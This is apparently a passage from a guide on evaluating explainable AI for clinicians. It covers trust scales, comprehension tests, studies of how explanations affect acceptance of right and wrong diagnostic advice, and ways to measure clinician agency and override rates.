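Studies of explanations therefore often also ask participants about the explanation itself. Jung and colleagues asked each participant whether an explanation was easy to understand, suitable for everyday clinical work and appealing to look at. These questions are useful to a designer, but they can't replace a comprehension test.

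### Trust questionnaires

The Trust in Automation Scale (Jian, Bisantz and Drury, 2000) has 12 statements that people rate from 1 to 7. Seven express trust, such as "I am confident in the system", and five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive". The team reverses the distrust ratings, so that a 2 becomes a 6, and averages all 12. In 2025 McGrath and colleagues validated the scale for AI, along with a short form that is more practical on a ward.

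The trust scale that Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues recommend for explainable AI includes the statement "I can count on it to be correct all the time". No clinical tool is correct all the time, so a well-informed doctor should disagree, and disagreeing lowers the tool's trust score.

Many researchers write their own questions. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* lists a wide variety, from "Do you trust the AI assistance?" to "The application enhances my trust in AI predictions". Because the wording differs so much, scores from different studies can't be compared. Some wording also makes a question hard to answer. The item "I trust the system as it provides interpretations of the results" asks about trust and the reason for it together, so a doctor who trusts the system because it has been right in the past has no good way to answer.

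Participants may also understand a study's terms differently from the researchers. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), a study of perceived understanding and perceived trust, recruited 128 people online and excluded anyone with a doctorate. Even so, 59.4% reported using XAI tools at least once a week. Some of them were probably counting ordinary chatbots as XAI tools.

It can also be unclear what the trust is based on. In their reanalysis, Mingels and colleagues found that trust and accountability were largely delegated to institutions. A doctor might rate their trust in the ward tool 6 out of 7 because the hospital approved it, and would have given the same score even if the tool had given no explanation.

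### When higher trust is a good result

A developer on the infant-video project that Sporsem and colleagues followed said that explainability "is about how much clinicians trust the output of the AI". By that standard, a team succeeds whenever clinicians trust the output more, even if the tool is bad.

*Optimal presentation of decision explanations* suggests that well-designed explanations may partly make up for the trust a system loses by being unreliable. This could lead staff to keep following a tool after its errors have given them good reason to stop.

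To find out whether trust is deserved, a team can collect a trust rating for each prediction and compare the right predictions with the wrong ones. Suppose clinicians rate the ward tool on 20 patients, half of them with wrong predictions, and get these average ratings out of 5:

| | Right predictions | Wrong predictions | Overall | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 3.4 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 0.4 |
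| With explanations | 4.2 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 0.2 |

With explanations, the overall trust rating rose from 3.2 to 4.1, but trust in wrong predictions rose more than trust in right ones. The ratings therefore became a poorer guide to which predictions are right, even though a paper could report the result as an increase in trust. A better explanation would widen the gap between trust in right predictions and trust in wrong ones, even if the overall rating stayed at 3.2 or fell.

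Real clinicians do trust wrong predictions that come with explanations. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) surveyed 33 physicians, 88% of whom agreed it was important for AI to explain a diagnosis. The physicians gave the best ratings to a box drawn around the suspicious area with a written report. Across the explanation methods in the survey, half of them trusted false diagnoses.

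### Do explanations raise trust?

In an early review of the evidence, *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024) screened 778 articles and found ten studies that measured how explanations affected practising clinicians' trust. Five found that explanations increased trust, three found no effect, and two found that the effect depended on factors such as the form of the explanation.

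This count gives a survey of 295 Taiwanese physicians the same weight as a study with two physicians. The survey found that physicians were more inclined to trust AI if they perceived its results as explainable, but this only links two opinions. In a pathology study, 70% of participants agreed that explanations had increased their trust, but people are not always good judges of what changed their minds. Another study did not clearly report how many clinicians took part or how it measured trust. Rosenbacke and colleagues judged the risk of bias to be at least moderate in all ten studies.

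One of the studies that found no effect is a good argument against using trust as the only measure. In it, 223 physicians viewed X-rays with and without marks explaining the advice. The marks made no meaningful difference to the physicians' confidence in their diagnoses, but the internal and emergency medicine physicians, who had no specialist training in radiology, made more accurate diagnoses with them. Measuring only confidence would have missed this benefit.

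The review's search ended in March 2023. In a more recent study, *Towards HCXAI*, Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez interviewed six healthcare professionals and surveyed 41. Clinical validation and algorithmic bias ranked above explainability as factors in trusting a tool, though participants still wanted explanations. These are stated opinions, and someone who believes validation matters most could still rate a tool more highly if it provides explanations.

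If clinicians do rate tools that way, a team can raise its trust scores by improving the explanations without fixing the model's errors. That would be bad for patients, so trust should not be the main measure of a project's success.

### A comparison of explanations for hospital admission

*Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025) compared three kinds of explanation in a study of ten clinicians at a hospital in Pavia, Italy, five in infectious diseases and five in emergency medicine. The models being explained predicted whether a COVID-19 patient needed to be in hospital or could be treated at home.

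Each clinician saw three explanations for each of ten real patients: a SHAP chart, a small decision tree fitted to similar patients, and a Bayesian network, a readable model that links the inputs through probabilities. The clinicians rated each explanation from 1 to 6 on whether it was intuitively understandable and whether it helped them "take a proper decision about the case at hand".

SHAP did best on both. The infectious disease specialists chose it as the most suitable explanation 72% of the time. The emergency doctors chose it 44% of the time and the decision tree 36%. One emergency doctor liked the tree because it resembled his mental flowcharts. The ratings varied a lot from person to person. Two clinicians independently rated each patient's explanations, and no pair reached even moderate agreement on any of the three methods.

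Five of the ten predictions were wrong, and the clinicians knew that some would be. They still agreed with 86% of the predictions on average. Even if they accepted all five correct ones, they must also have accepted an average of at least 3.6 of the five wrong ones, or 72%, although they said that SHAP helped them to decide properly.

SHAP may not be the cause of this, for several reasons. The clinicians gave their verdict only after seeing all three explanations, and the study had no comparison group without explanations. The correct predictions all came first, which may have built trust. The wrong predictions also seem to have involved harder cases, and "wrong" meant that the prediction differed from what doctors had decided during the pandemic, which may not always have been the best decision. The study does show that clinicians can rate an explanation highly and still often accept wrong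 predictions.

Preferences can also change from case to case. In *Bridging the Trust Gap* (2026), 14 health professionals in Bangladesh compared explanations of risk in pregnancy. Eleven preferred a combination of rules and SHAP for each of the first two cases, but only eight did for the third, more complex case. All 14 had less than five years' experience, so senior doctors might have chosen differently.

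Doctors and patients may differ as well. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a November news report, describes a study using clinical scenarios in which physicians and people standing in for patients both valued explanations about causes and mechanisms, but the patient group was significantly more satisfied with counterfactuals. Since even clinicians in the German cardiovascular study misread counterfactuals, a hospital should test whether patients understand them before showing them to patients.

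### Explaining a case to a colleague

A physician can rate an explanation fairly well and still be unwilling to vouch for it. In *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues, 2025), eight physicians from two German epilepsy departments read reports on ten real patients who had briefly lost consciousness. The possible diagnoses were an epileptic seizure, a faint and a psychogenic seizure, which looks like epilepsy but has a psychological cause.

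After giving a diagnosis and explaining it in their own words, the physicians rated three kinds of argument from the system. One named two features that supported the diagnosis, another described changes that would have led to a different diagnosis, and the third gave reasons for ruling out the alternatives. The physicians rated all three at least moderately comprehensible and found the argument from supporting features the most comprehensible and plausible. But they mostly gave low ratings when asked whether they would explain a case to a colleague in a similar way.

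This was odd, because their own explanations often looked similar. They listed symptoms, ruled out other diagnoses, and often described a case as typical. In interviews afterwards, they said nobody had told them how reliable the explanations were or how uncertain the predictions were. They also disliked getting the same types of argument for every patient, however simple or ambiguous the case.

The plausibility ratings warrant some caution. The team used LIME to find the two most important features for each argument from supporting features. If medical experts had not listed those features as relevant to the diagnosis, the team replaced them with less important ones that the experts had listed. This makes an argument sound more sensible but hides any case where the model relied on something strange.

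The physicians may also have needed little help, since all eight agreed on the correct diagnosis in eight of the ten cases. Even so, the question about a colleague is worth copying because it is easy to add to a questionnaire and makes physicians imagine defending the explanation to someone who could challenge it.

### A one-hour test for the ward tool

*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends that future studies measure faithfulness, comprehension, decision quality, and whether trust matches the tool's reliability. It also suggests comparing a prediction alone, a prediction with an explanation, and a prediction with both an explanation and its uncertainty. This comparison would help address the complaint of the German epilepsy specialists, who had explanations but no information about uncertainty.

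A hospital can cover the questions of understanding and trust in about an hour per clinician:

| Task | Minutes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Study eight past patients, with or without explanations | 10 | None; this is practice |
| Rate clarity, usability and trust | 10 | Opinions |
| Predict which of ten new patients set off an alert | 15 | Number correct, compared between the two groups |
| Look for planted errors on twelve screens | 15 | Errors caught and false objections |
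| Say which facts the tool used, and what lowering the lactate would do | 10 | Misreadings, counted by type |

Clinicians give their opinions before the test because people who have just struggled with a test may rate the tool more harshly. Clinicians who practised without explanations rate only the rest of the screen, and they see a few explanations before they look for errors. A team comparing two explanation methods should present both in the same format, or it may measure only a preference for one format, such as sentences over charts.

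The team should then compare each person's opinions with their answers. Suppose nine of the ten clinicians who practised with explanations call them clear, but five of those nine think lowering the lactate would cut the patient's risk by 15 points. The designer might change the label on the bar from "Lactate +15" to "High lactate: a warning sign, not a treatment target" and test the new label on ten people who have not seen the old one.

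## Testing whether clinicians accept good advice and reject bad advice

To learn what clinicians do with a wrong prediction, a team has to give them some wrong advice and record what they decide, because comprehension tests and trust ratings don't measure this.

In the basic experiment, clinicians judge past cases in three rounds, first alone, then with the tool's prediction, and then with the prediction and an explanation. The researchers know the right answer to every case and include some wrong predictions. The second round shows the effect of the prediction, and the third shows what the explanation adds. If the researchers skip the second round, they will attribute the prediction's effect to the explanation.

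### A worked example with 200 cases

Suppose the ward tool's team runs this experiment on 200 past cases and asks clinicians whether each patient will deteriorate. The most informative cases are those in which the clinician and the tool disagree. Two measures cover them:

- The correction rate is the share of the clinician's own errors that good advice puts right.
- The resistance rate is the share of the clinician's own right answers that survive bad advice.

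| Clinician's first answer | Tool's advice | Cases | Right after prediction only | Right after explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 128 | 128 | 128 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 24 | 32 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | 14 | 10 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| All | | 200 | 166 (83%) | 170 (85%) |

The explanation raises accuracy by two points. It raises the correction rate from 60% to 80% but lowers the resistance rate from 70% to 50%, and a paper might report only the gain in accuracy.

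With the prediction alone, the clinicians follow 60% of the good advice and 30% of the bad. With the explanation, they follow 80% and 50%. Both figures rise by 20 points, so the explanation has made the clinicians more likely to follow the tool's advice without making them better at telling good advice from bad. Accuracy goes up because good advice is twice as common as bad in these disagreements.

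The explanation could stop helping if the model gets worse. If the 60 disagreements split evenly between good and bad advice, the same rates give six more corrections and six fewer refusals of bad advice, so accuracy stays the same. If bad advice outnumbers good by two to one, the explanation lowers accuracy by two points. Even at 85% accuracy, the hospital may be worse off if the eight extra corrections each save an unnecessary call, while the four extra errors each lead a nurse to stop worrying about a patient who is bleeding.

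The tool alone would get 168 cases right, or 84%. A clinician who always knew when to follow the tool and when to trust their own judgment would get 188, or 94%, so a better design could improve accuracy considerably.

With only 20 cases of bad advice, a fall from 14 refusals to 10 could easily be due to chance. The team can include more wrong predictions than the tool makes in practice, then use the tool's real error rate to weight how often clinicians accepted good advice and rejected bad advice. But people grow suspicious if half the advice is wrong, which limits how many wrong predictions the team can add. The tool's own past mistakes make better test material than random wrong answers, which may be absurd and so easy to reject.

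### Skin diagnosis by lay people and physicians

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues; preprint December 2025, *Nature Medicine* August 2026) reports two experiments with photographs of skin. In the first, 623 lay people decided whether each of 12 images showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten images and wrong about two.

Each participant saw one of four kinds of advice: a prediction with the model's confidence, a heat map, similar images with the same label, or a written explanation from the language model GPT-4V. Some participants gave their own answer before seeing the advice. Others saw the advice first and then reconsidered with the advice hidden.

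According to the preprint, lay people's accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8% with AI. The changes for each kind of advice, in percentage points, were:

| Advice | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Language-model text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

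Much as in the 200-case example, the text helped most overall because the AI was usually right, but it did the most harm when the AI was wrong. Compared with the bare prediction, it added 4.8 points when the advice was right and subtracted 6.5 when it was wrong. If people had behaved the same way with a less accurate model, the text would have lost its advantage over the bare prediction once the model was right less than about 58% of the time.

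The language model generated reasons to fit the prediction it was given. When the AI wrongly called a harmless but unusual mole a melanoma, the text cited a mismatch between the mole's two halves. The language model rarely invented features but often cited ones that were only partly present or hard to see. Lay people followed correct advice that came with text even when dermatologists had rated the text poor.

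### Are physicians harder to mislead?

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had a harder task, typing up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 images. The AI was wrong on an average of 2.5 images. Without AI, the physicians' first choice was right 11.5% of the time. The prediction alone raised this by 25.8 percentage points, and the language-model text raised it by 17.7.

Zewe writes in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, MIT's account of the published study, that clinicians performed best with only a prediction. In this sample, they did 8.1 points better with the prediction alone than with the written explanation, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.268). The 95% confidence interval runs from about 21 points worse with the written explanation to 4 points better. The experiment therefore does not establish that written explanations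 are worse for physicians.

Wrong advice had almost no effect on the physicians' accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians are resilient to AI errors. However, the physicians started at only 11.5% accuracy, so wrong advice could not lower it much. If they were equally accurate on the images that the AI got wrong, each physician had about 0.3 correct answers that bad advice could change, or around 44 across the whole group and 11 for each kind of advice. The lay people started at about 70%, so bad advice could lower their accuracy much more.

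Accuracy also misses most of the ways a physician could follow bad advice. For example, a physician might first type "eczema" for a patient with Lyme disease, then change her answer to ringworm because the AI wrongly suggested it. She scores zero both times, even though she followed bad advice. Since the physicians' first choice was usually wrong, this could have happened often. A better test of resilience would count how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis, and use cases that most of them diagnose correctly without the AI.

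The comparison with 320 medical students is fairer because they did the same task. More of the students were "deferential", meaning that they got cases right only when the AI was right (p = 0.037). But this label depends partly on skill. A lay person who ignores the AI and gets half of the difficult images right has a 25% chance of misjudging both images that the AI got wrong. For someone who gets 70% right, the chance is 9%. The definition therefore partly explains why deferential people had lower unaided accuracy.

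Other research suggests that bad advice can mislead clinicians. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment on choosing antidepressants (Jacobs and colleagues, 2021) in which explanations of incorrect predictions made clinicians' decisions worse. In the Pavia study described earlier, clinicians accepted most of the wrong predictions about hospital admission.

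The language-model text did have one benefit for the physicians in the skin experiment. Their confidence correlated more strongly with their accuracy when they had the text than when they had no AI (0.49 versus 0.08). Knowing when they are likely to be wrong could help physicians decide when to refer a patient, though the experiment did not test referrals.

### Step-by-step reasons for radiologists

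A study of specialists found nearly the opposite about written explanations. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases from a medical journal's picture quiz. One group had no AI. The others got GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis.

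The radiologists who got the step-by-step argument were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 points higher than the group without AI and 7.2 points higher than the group with the plain diagnosis. The table shows how often each group's answer matched the AI's first suggestion. The ranges cover cases where the accompanying explanation was right and cases where it was wrong.

| Advice | Matched a right diagnosis | Matched a wrong diagnosis |
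|---|---|---|
| Plain diagnosis | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step argument | 91–94% | 30% |

The result for the list is worrying because doctors learn to consider several diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early. The Dutch paediatricians who rated kinds of information had also asked to see alternatives. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses can look complete, so doctors stop considering others.

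The evidence for step-by-step explanations is weaker than the accuracy figures suggest. GPT-4 was also more accurate when asked to reason step by step, with 80% of its diagnoses right, compared with 75% of the plain diagnoses and 65% of the first suggestions on the lists. So the radiologists in that group had better advice as well as a different explanation. Their advantage remained when the researchers adjusted for whether the advice was right. It disappeared when they kept only the cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong, though this excluded the cases where the advice made the most difference.

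The radiologists did not record an answer before seeing the advice, so nobody can calculate their correction and resistance rates. Some of those who gave the same wrong diagnosis as the advice might have made that mistake without it.

### Differences between individual clinicians

An explanation can make some people perform worse even when this isn't visible in the average. Nicolson and colleagues asked nine sonographers and one junior obstetric doctor to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images of its head. They judged 65 images without help, then with a model's estimate, and then with both the estimate and an explanation, with at least a day between rounds. The explanation showed parts of the image next to similar parts of the model's training images.

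The average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the model's estimate. It fell to 14.3 with the explanation, but this further drop was not significant. With the explanation, six participants improved by between 0.2 and 7.1 days, and four got worse by between 0.4 and 4.6 days. One participant's rate of agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98%. Another's fell from 97% to 69%, and that participant wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought".

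Age, experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit from explanations, so a hospital cannot assume that giving them only to junior staff, for example, would reach the people they help. With only ten participants, though, the study could have missed any predictor that was not very strong. The sonographers were also novices at this task, because they normally measure the head instead of judging gestational age by eye. The explanation always came last, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

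Reliance needs a different measure when clinicians estimate a number, because the advice can be slightly or very wrong. One option is the weight of advice, which measures how far people move towards the model's estimate. Panigutti and colleagues used it for their heart-attack predictions. In the ultrasound study, it averaged 0.65 with the estimate alone and 0.71 with the explanation, again not a significant change.

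The weight of advice does not measure whether a person was right to move towards the model's estimate. Nicolson and colleagues therefore define reliance as appropriate if a person moves towards an estimate that was closer to the truth than their own, or does not move towards one that was further away. By this measure, 66% of responses were appropriate with the estimate alone and 69% with the explanation.

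This definition can penalise a good decision. Suppose the true age is 200 days, a sonographer estimates 190 and the model predicts 215. The model is further off, so by this definition she should ignore it. If she moves to 200, she is exactly right, but the study would count this as over-reliance. A team that uses this measure should also report the size of the errors, as this study did.

### Ignoring good advice

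Ignoring good advice can cause more errors in total than following bad advice, though discussions of safety tend to concentrate on the latter. In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024), 125 radiologists, other doctors and trainees looked for bleeding on 50 head scans. Each person read every scan three times in separate sessions, once without AI, once with a prediction, and once with a prediction and marks on the scan. The order was random, which avoids the practice problem in the ultrasound study.

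Rejecting correct advice hurt performance more than accepting wrong advice did. The marks made people less likely to reject correct advice and improved their accuracy, especially on difficult scans that showed bleeding.

*Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) describes what appears to be the same experiment, now published in *The Lancet Digital Health*. Correct advice with marks increased the odds of a right diagnosis by 84% compared with no AI. That figure combines the effects of the advice and the marks, and it excludes scans where the advice was wrong. Correct advice with marks also saved about two seconds a scan, but the difference was not significant.

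The finding on ignored advice depends partly on the AI being right 80% of the time, which gave each person 40 chances to reject good advice and only ten to accept bad advice. Rejecting 15% of the good advice would produce six errors, while accepting 40% of the bad advice would produce only four. The total harm matters to a hospital, but it does not show that clinicians are generally too stubborn.

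Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini (2026), in *Calibrating Reliance*, found stubbornness in a larger set of six studies, in which 314 medical professionals read knee scans, spinal X-rays, heart traces or images of the gut. Participants recorded their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's. When the two differed, they changed their minds only 28% of the time. The pooled results imply that they corrected roughly a third of their errors when the AI gave good advice and resisted bad advice over 80% of the time. The exception was a spinal X-ray study with only seven participants, who corrected most of their errors when given good advice.

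Accuracy rose only slightly on average, by 2 points according to the abstract and 3.5 according to the results section. Even a good tool does little to improve the accuracy of clinicians who rarely follow its advice.

Cabitza and colleagues also propose a single score for appropriate reliance, and the pooled result was 28%. The formula can produce a low score even when clinicians use advice well, because it divides by all cases, including those where the clinician and the AI agree. When both are right, the case counts as a success only if the clinician becomes more confident, which is impossible for a clinician who was already certain.

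In the 200-case example with the prediction only, clinicians handle 38 of the 60 disagreements well, or 63%. Suppose their confidence also rises in 32 of the 128 cases where both are right, and falls in three of the 12 where both are wrong. The score would be 73 out of 200, or 37%. Cabitza and colleagues suggest corrective measures for scores below 20%, but a team should look at the correction and resistance rates first, because they show whether clinicians need to accept more good advice or reject more bad advice.

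### How much explanations add

Explanations seem to help a little on average. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 27 articles on classification tasks, in which people choose between set options. In the comparison between AI advice with and without explanations, which covered 7,706 participants, explanations added a small gain. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true effect may be smaller.

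The analysis found no significant difference between feature attributions, counterfactuals and explanations by example. It covers tasks outside medicine, and an average over many tasks cannot show which explanation suits a particular ward. But the choice between SHAP and counterfactuals is unlikely to transform decisions on its own.

Results from individual medical studies are broadly similar. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis* (2025), explanations raised dermatologists' balanced accuracy by 2.8 points compared with the same kind of AI advice without them. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on melanomas and on harmless lesions, so a dermatologist can't score well by calling every lesion harmless. Eye tracking showed that dermatologists made more fixations when they disagreed with the AI or examined complex lesions, which the researchers interpret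 as greater mental effort. If so, clinicians may have less energy to disagree with the AI at the end of a long shift, when they may also need its help most.

*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) suggests a larger benefit, but its results are harder to interpret. Eight professionals each marked brief disturbances of sleep in about 12 hours of recordings, working alone, with plain AI suggestions, or with a transparent version. They saw the AI's suggestions either from the start or as a check after they had finished. When used as a check, the transparent version produced a median improvement of about 30% over the plain one in marking individual disturbances.

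The transparent version showed the model's confidence and decision threshold as well as feature attributions, so any of these could have caused the improvement. The researchers also measured performance against two standards. People working with the AI clearly did better than people working alone on the standard used to train it. But someone who copied the AI would tend to do well on that standard, whether or not the AI was actually right.

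### Stated scepticism and actual reliance

Kraft and colleagues, citing a 2021 study led by Gaube, note that some clinicians say they are sceptical of AI advice but rely on it anyway. They also describe a 2024 study by Prinster and colleagues, in which radiologists were more accurate and more receptive to the AI when it explained its advice using features in the image rather than typical examples. The radiologists were largely unaware that the type of explanation had influenced them.

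The ultrasound study shows a similar gap between participants' attitudes and their behaviour. Their comfort with using such a tool in their own practice fell from 4.3 to 3.5 out of 5 over the study, and their trust ratings did not rise. Yet they moved about two thirds of the way towards the model's estimates, and their errors shrank by more than a third.

Participants who said the explanations had helped them did tend to improve. Nicolson and colleagues contrast this with an earlier prescribing study by Nagendran and colleagues, which found no correlation between how useful clinicians said explanations were and how much the explanations influenced them. The correlation in the newer study comes from only ten people, so it is unreliable. The two studies also measured different things, improvement and influence, and an explanation can influence someone without improving their decision.

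Sceptical staff may therefore still be prone to automation bias. Even if the ward's nurses say they would never trust an algorithm over their own eyes, the team should test them on the case of the man whose heart medication hides his bleeding, show them a low predicted risk, and count how many leave him until the next round.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

One remedy is to have clinicians commit to a judgment before the tool shows its own. This should protect them from anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer they see. Xu and colleagues recommend this approach, and Zewe describes a version in which the AI then suggests other conditions to consider.

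The skin experiments give this only moderate support. Among both lay people and physicians, final accuracy did not differ between deciding first and seeing the advice first. The share of deferential participants was higher when they saw the advice first, by an average of 8.4 percentage points among lay people, though this difference was not significant. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, in the group with language-model text. These figures use the same definition of deference as before, so they are only a rough guide to how often people followed bad advice.

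Committing to an answer before seeing the advice may also make people too attached to it. Participants in the six experiments that Cabitza and colleagues combined all committed first, and they ignored a lot of good advice. No group saw the advice first, so we can't tell how much the order contributed. But Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic support in which suggestions improved accuracy when they came before doctors had formed a hypothesis and did little afterwards. If the main danger is that doctors miss a rare diagnosis, an early suggestion may be better.

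Sleep scorers who used the AI to check their finished work took longer than those who had its help from the start, and most preferred having it from the start. A hospital that cannot spare the extra time could reserve the later check for decisions that are hard to reverse.

Another problem with the ward tool is that an alert is itself the advice, so a nurse who gets one can no longer judge the patient without it. The hospital could instead ask nurses to rate their concern about every patient, from 0 to 3, at each round of observations. On a ward with 24 patients and six rounds a day, at ten seconds a rating, this would take 24 minutes of nursing time a day. That adds to the nurses' workload, but the ratings would also show where nurses and the tool disagree, including patients who worry the nurses but have not set off an alert.

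### Withholding predictions or dividing the cases

The heart-failure patients in the earlier pilot wanted their tool to show no prediction when it could not make a reliable one. Withholding these predictions protects clinicians from some bad advice, but it also takes away some good advice.

Suppose the ward tool withholds its 30 least certain predictions in the 200-case experiment. In twelve of these cases the clinician was right and the tool was wrong, in ten the reverse was true, and in the other eight they agreed. With explanations, clinicians would have kept six of their twelve right answers and corrected eight of their ten errors, giving 14 right answers. Without the advice, they keep all twelve right answers but correct none of the errors. They therefore do slightly worse, even though the tool has withheld more than half of its harmful advice.

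If the withheld predictions had included only five that would have been useful, clinicians would have got 10 of these disagreements right with the advice and 12 without it. So withholding predictions helps only if the tool's uncertainty is a good guide to which ones would do harm. A team can check this on past cases before choosing a cut-off. The team should also check which patients lose their predictions, because a model may well be least certain about groups that were rare in its training data.

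When the tool withholds a prediction, a nurse on the ward who sees no alert may assume that the risk is low. The screen should show "No reliable estimate for this patient" and the reason if it is known, such as a missing blood test. Withholding unreliable predictions still doesn't prevent the tool from showing ones that are confident and wrong.

A more radical proposal is to stop combining human and machine judgments on the same case. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, an experiment with professional radiologists, found that AI predictions did not always improve their performance, but information about the patient's context did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they had seen themselves.

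The second mistake is easy to make with the ward tool, because a doctor's worry and the tool's alert may both be based on the same lactate result. An explanation could help if it showed her that the tool had used only information she already had.

The paper concludes that unless radiologists can overcome these mistakes, it is best to give each case either to a human or to the AI, and rarely to a human with AI help. *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), a Marginal Revolution blog post about the paper, gives a more optimistic view of collaboration in general, partly because its writer often works with Google's AI. That is only one person's experience, but radiology may be an unusually difficult setting for collaboration.

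Dividing cases between software and clinicians would work better for some scans than on the ward. A hospital might let software clear the most obviously normal images, provided that the hospital audits a sample for missed disease. The ward tool cannot examine a patient, so somebody still has to do that. Dividing the cases also removes clinicians from some decisions altogether, which matters because agency involves more than good decisions.

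## Measuring clinician agency

A ward doctor could accept all of the tool's good advice, reject all of the bad, and still have little agency. Her rejections might have no effect, or she might be unable to work without the tool. A team that says its project supports agency therefore has to measure agency separately from decision quality. The table splits agency into six parts that a hospital can observe. Its questionnaire item comes from *Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI* (Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza, 2025), and its log entries are invented.

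| Part of agency | Measure | Example | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forming a judgment apart from the tool | Share of decisions with an assessment recorded before the tool's output appears | "02:10, nurse's concern 2 out of 3. 02:14, alert, risk 0.32" | Busy nurses may give every patient the same rating |
| Understanding enough to question the tool | Share of rejected alerts with a reason that someone can check | "Rejected: seizure 20 minutes before blood test" | People pick the first reason on a drop-down list |
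| Overriding without penalty or undue delay | Time until an override takes effect, and any consequences for the person | "03:12, doctor cancels review. 03:55, intensive care team stands down" | The log omits people who wanted to override but didn't try |
| Feeling in control | Questionnaire | "At every stage, I felt fully in control of the decision-making process" | The feeling may not match the facts |
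| Keeping skills | Performance without the tool, compared with performance before it arrived | "Tool hidden: doctors identified 38 of 50 patients who deteriorated. Before installation: 41" | The workload or the patients may have changed too |
| Changing the tool | Share of staff requests adopted, and who decided | "Nurses asked for a threshold of 0.35. Committee agreed; live after 19 days" | Ten new colours count for more than one new threshold |

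A nurse with twelve patients can rate them all 1 in half a minute, so the log can record a rating before every alert even if the nurse never assessed the patients. The team can check the ratings against what later happened to the patients. If patients rated 3 deteriorate no more often than patients rated 0, nurses are probably entering the ratings as a formality.

Recording clinicians' reasons for their decisions helps to distinguish questioning a tool from ignoring it. In a German kidney study that Van Dort and colleagues reviewed, physicians who could not understand the rationale for a recommendation would go back to their own assessment. This keeps them in control of the decision, but they would also dismiss good advice if they could not understand its rationale.

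Some changes to a tool matter much more than others. In the same review, clinicians using a sepsis alert valued being able to adjust its sensitivity to their setting and patients, which affects their work far more than a new colour scheme would. A low number of requests could mean that staff are satisfied or that they have given up asking.

### Reading an override rate

The override rate is easy to collect and easy to misread. Suppose three wards use different tools, and each gets 100 alerts a month:

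| Ward | False alerts | Overrides | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 60 | 55 | Poor tool, easy to override |
| South | 10 | 9 | Good tool, easy to override |
| East | 60 | 9 | Poor tool, and each override takes a 20-minute phone call |

South and East have the same override rate, but East's staff do at least 50 unnecessary reviews a month. A manager who saw only the override rates might conclude that North had the worst tool and that East's tool was fine.

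The team therefore needs to know how many alerts were false and roughly how often clinicians wanted to override an alert but didn't. It could pick 20 accepted alerts a month and ask the clinician who accepted each one, "Would you have cancelled this review if one tap had been enough?" If the answer is yes for six of them, the sample contains six unwanted reviews that the log doesn't show as overrides. It is best to ask before the end of the shift, because once clinicians know how the patient did, they will find it hard to remember what they wanted at the time.

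Penalties for overriding the tool rarely appear in a log, because they may be no more than a consultant's remark at a meeting. They can also come from patients. One physician in the kidney study thought it would be a problem if a patient knew that the AI had reached a different decision from the doctor. An anonymous survey could ask staff whether anyone has criticised them for overriding the tool, but it would miss those who never dare to override it, since they would truthfully answer no.

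### Felt control and actual control

Some researchers define agency only as a feeling. Fregosi's 2025 research plan, *How to Explain in XAI?*, for example, defines it as the subjective experience of authorship and responsibility over one's decisions. A questionnaire can measure that experience, but it can't show whether a doctor's decision had any effect.

The scale by Fregosi and colleagues has 22 statements, which clinicians rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree). The statements cover influence (whether the system steered or constrained the clinician), ownership (whether the decisions felt like the clinician's own) and responsibility. The team wrote its own scale because it knew of no validated scale that directly measures sense of agency in clinical decisions or in human-computer interaction. In another version of the research plan, Fregosi instead names an adapted Sense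 of Agency Scale, validated in Italian. Researchers would still need to check that such a scale works for diagnostic decisions.

Some of the 22 items could penalise a tool for being useful. One reads, "Even without the system's recommendations, I would have reached essentially the same decisions." A doctor whose mistakes the tool has corrected should disagree, which lowers her ownership score. Another item asks whether the recommendations made her question her own judgment. A yes counts as influence by the system, even though the scale is meant to test designs that are supposed to make clinicians question their judgment.

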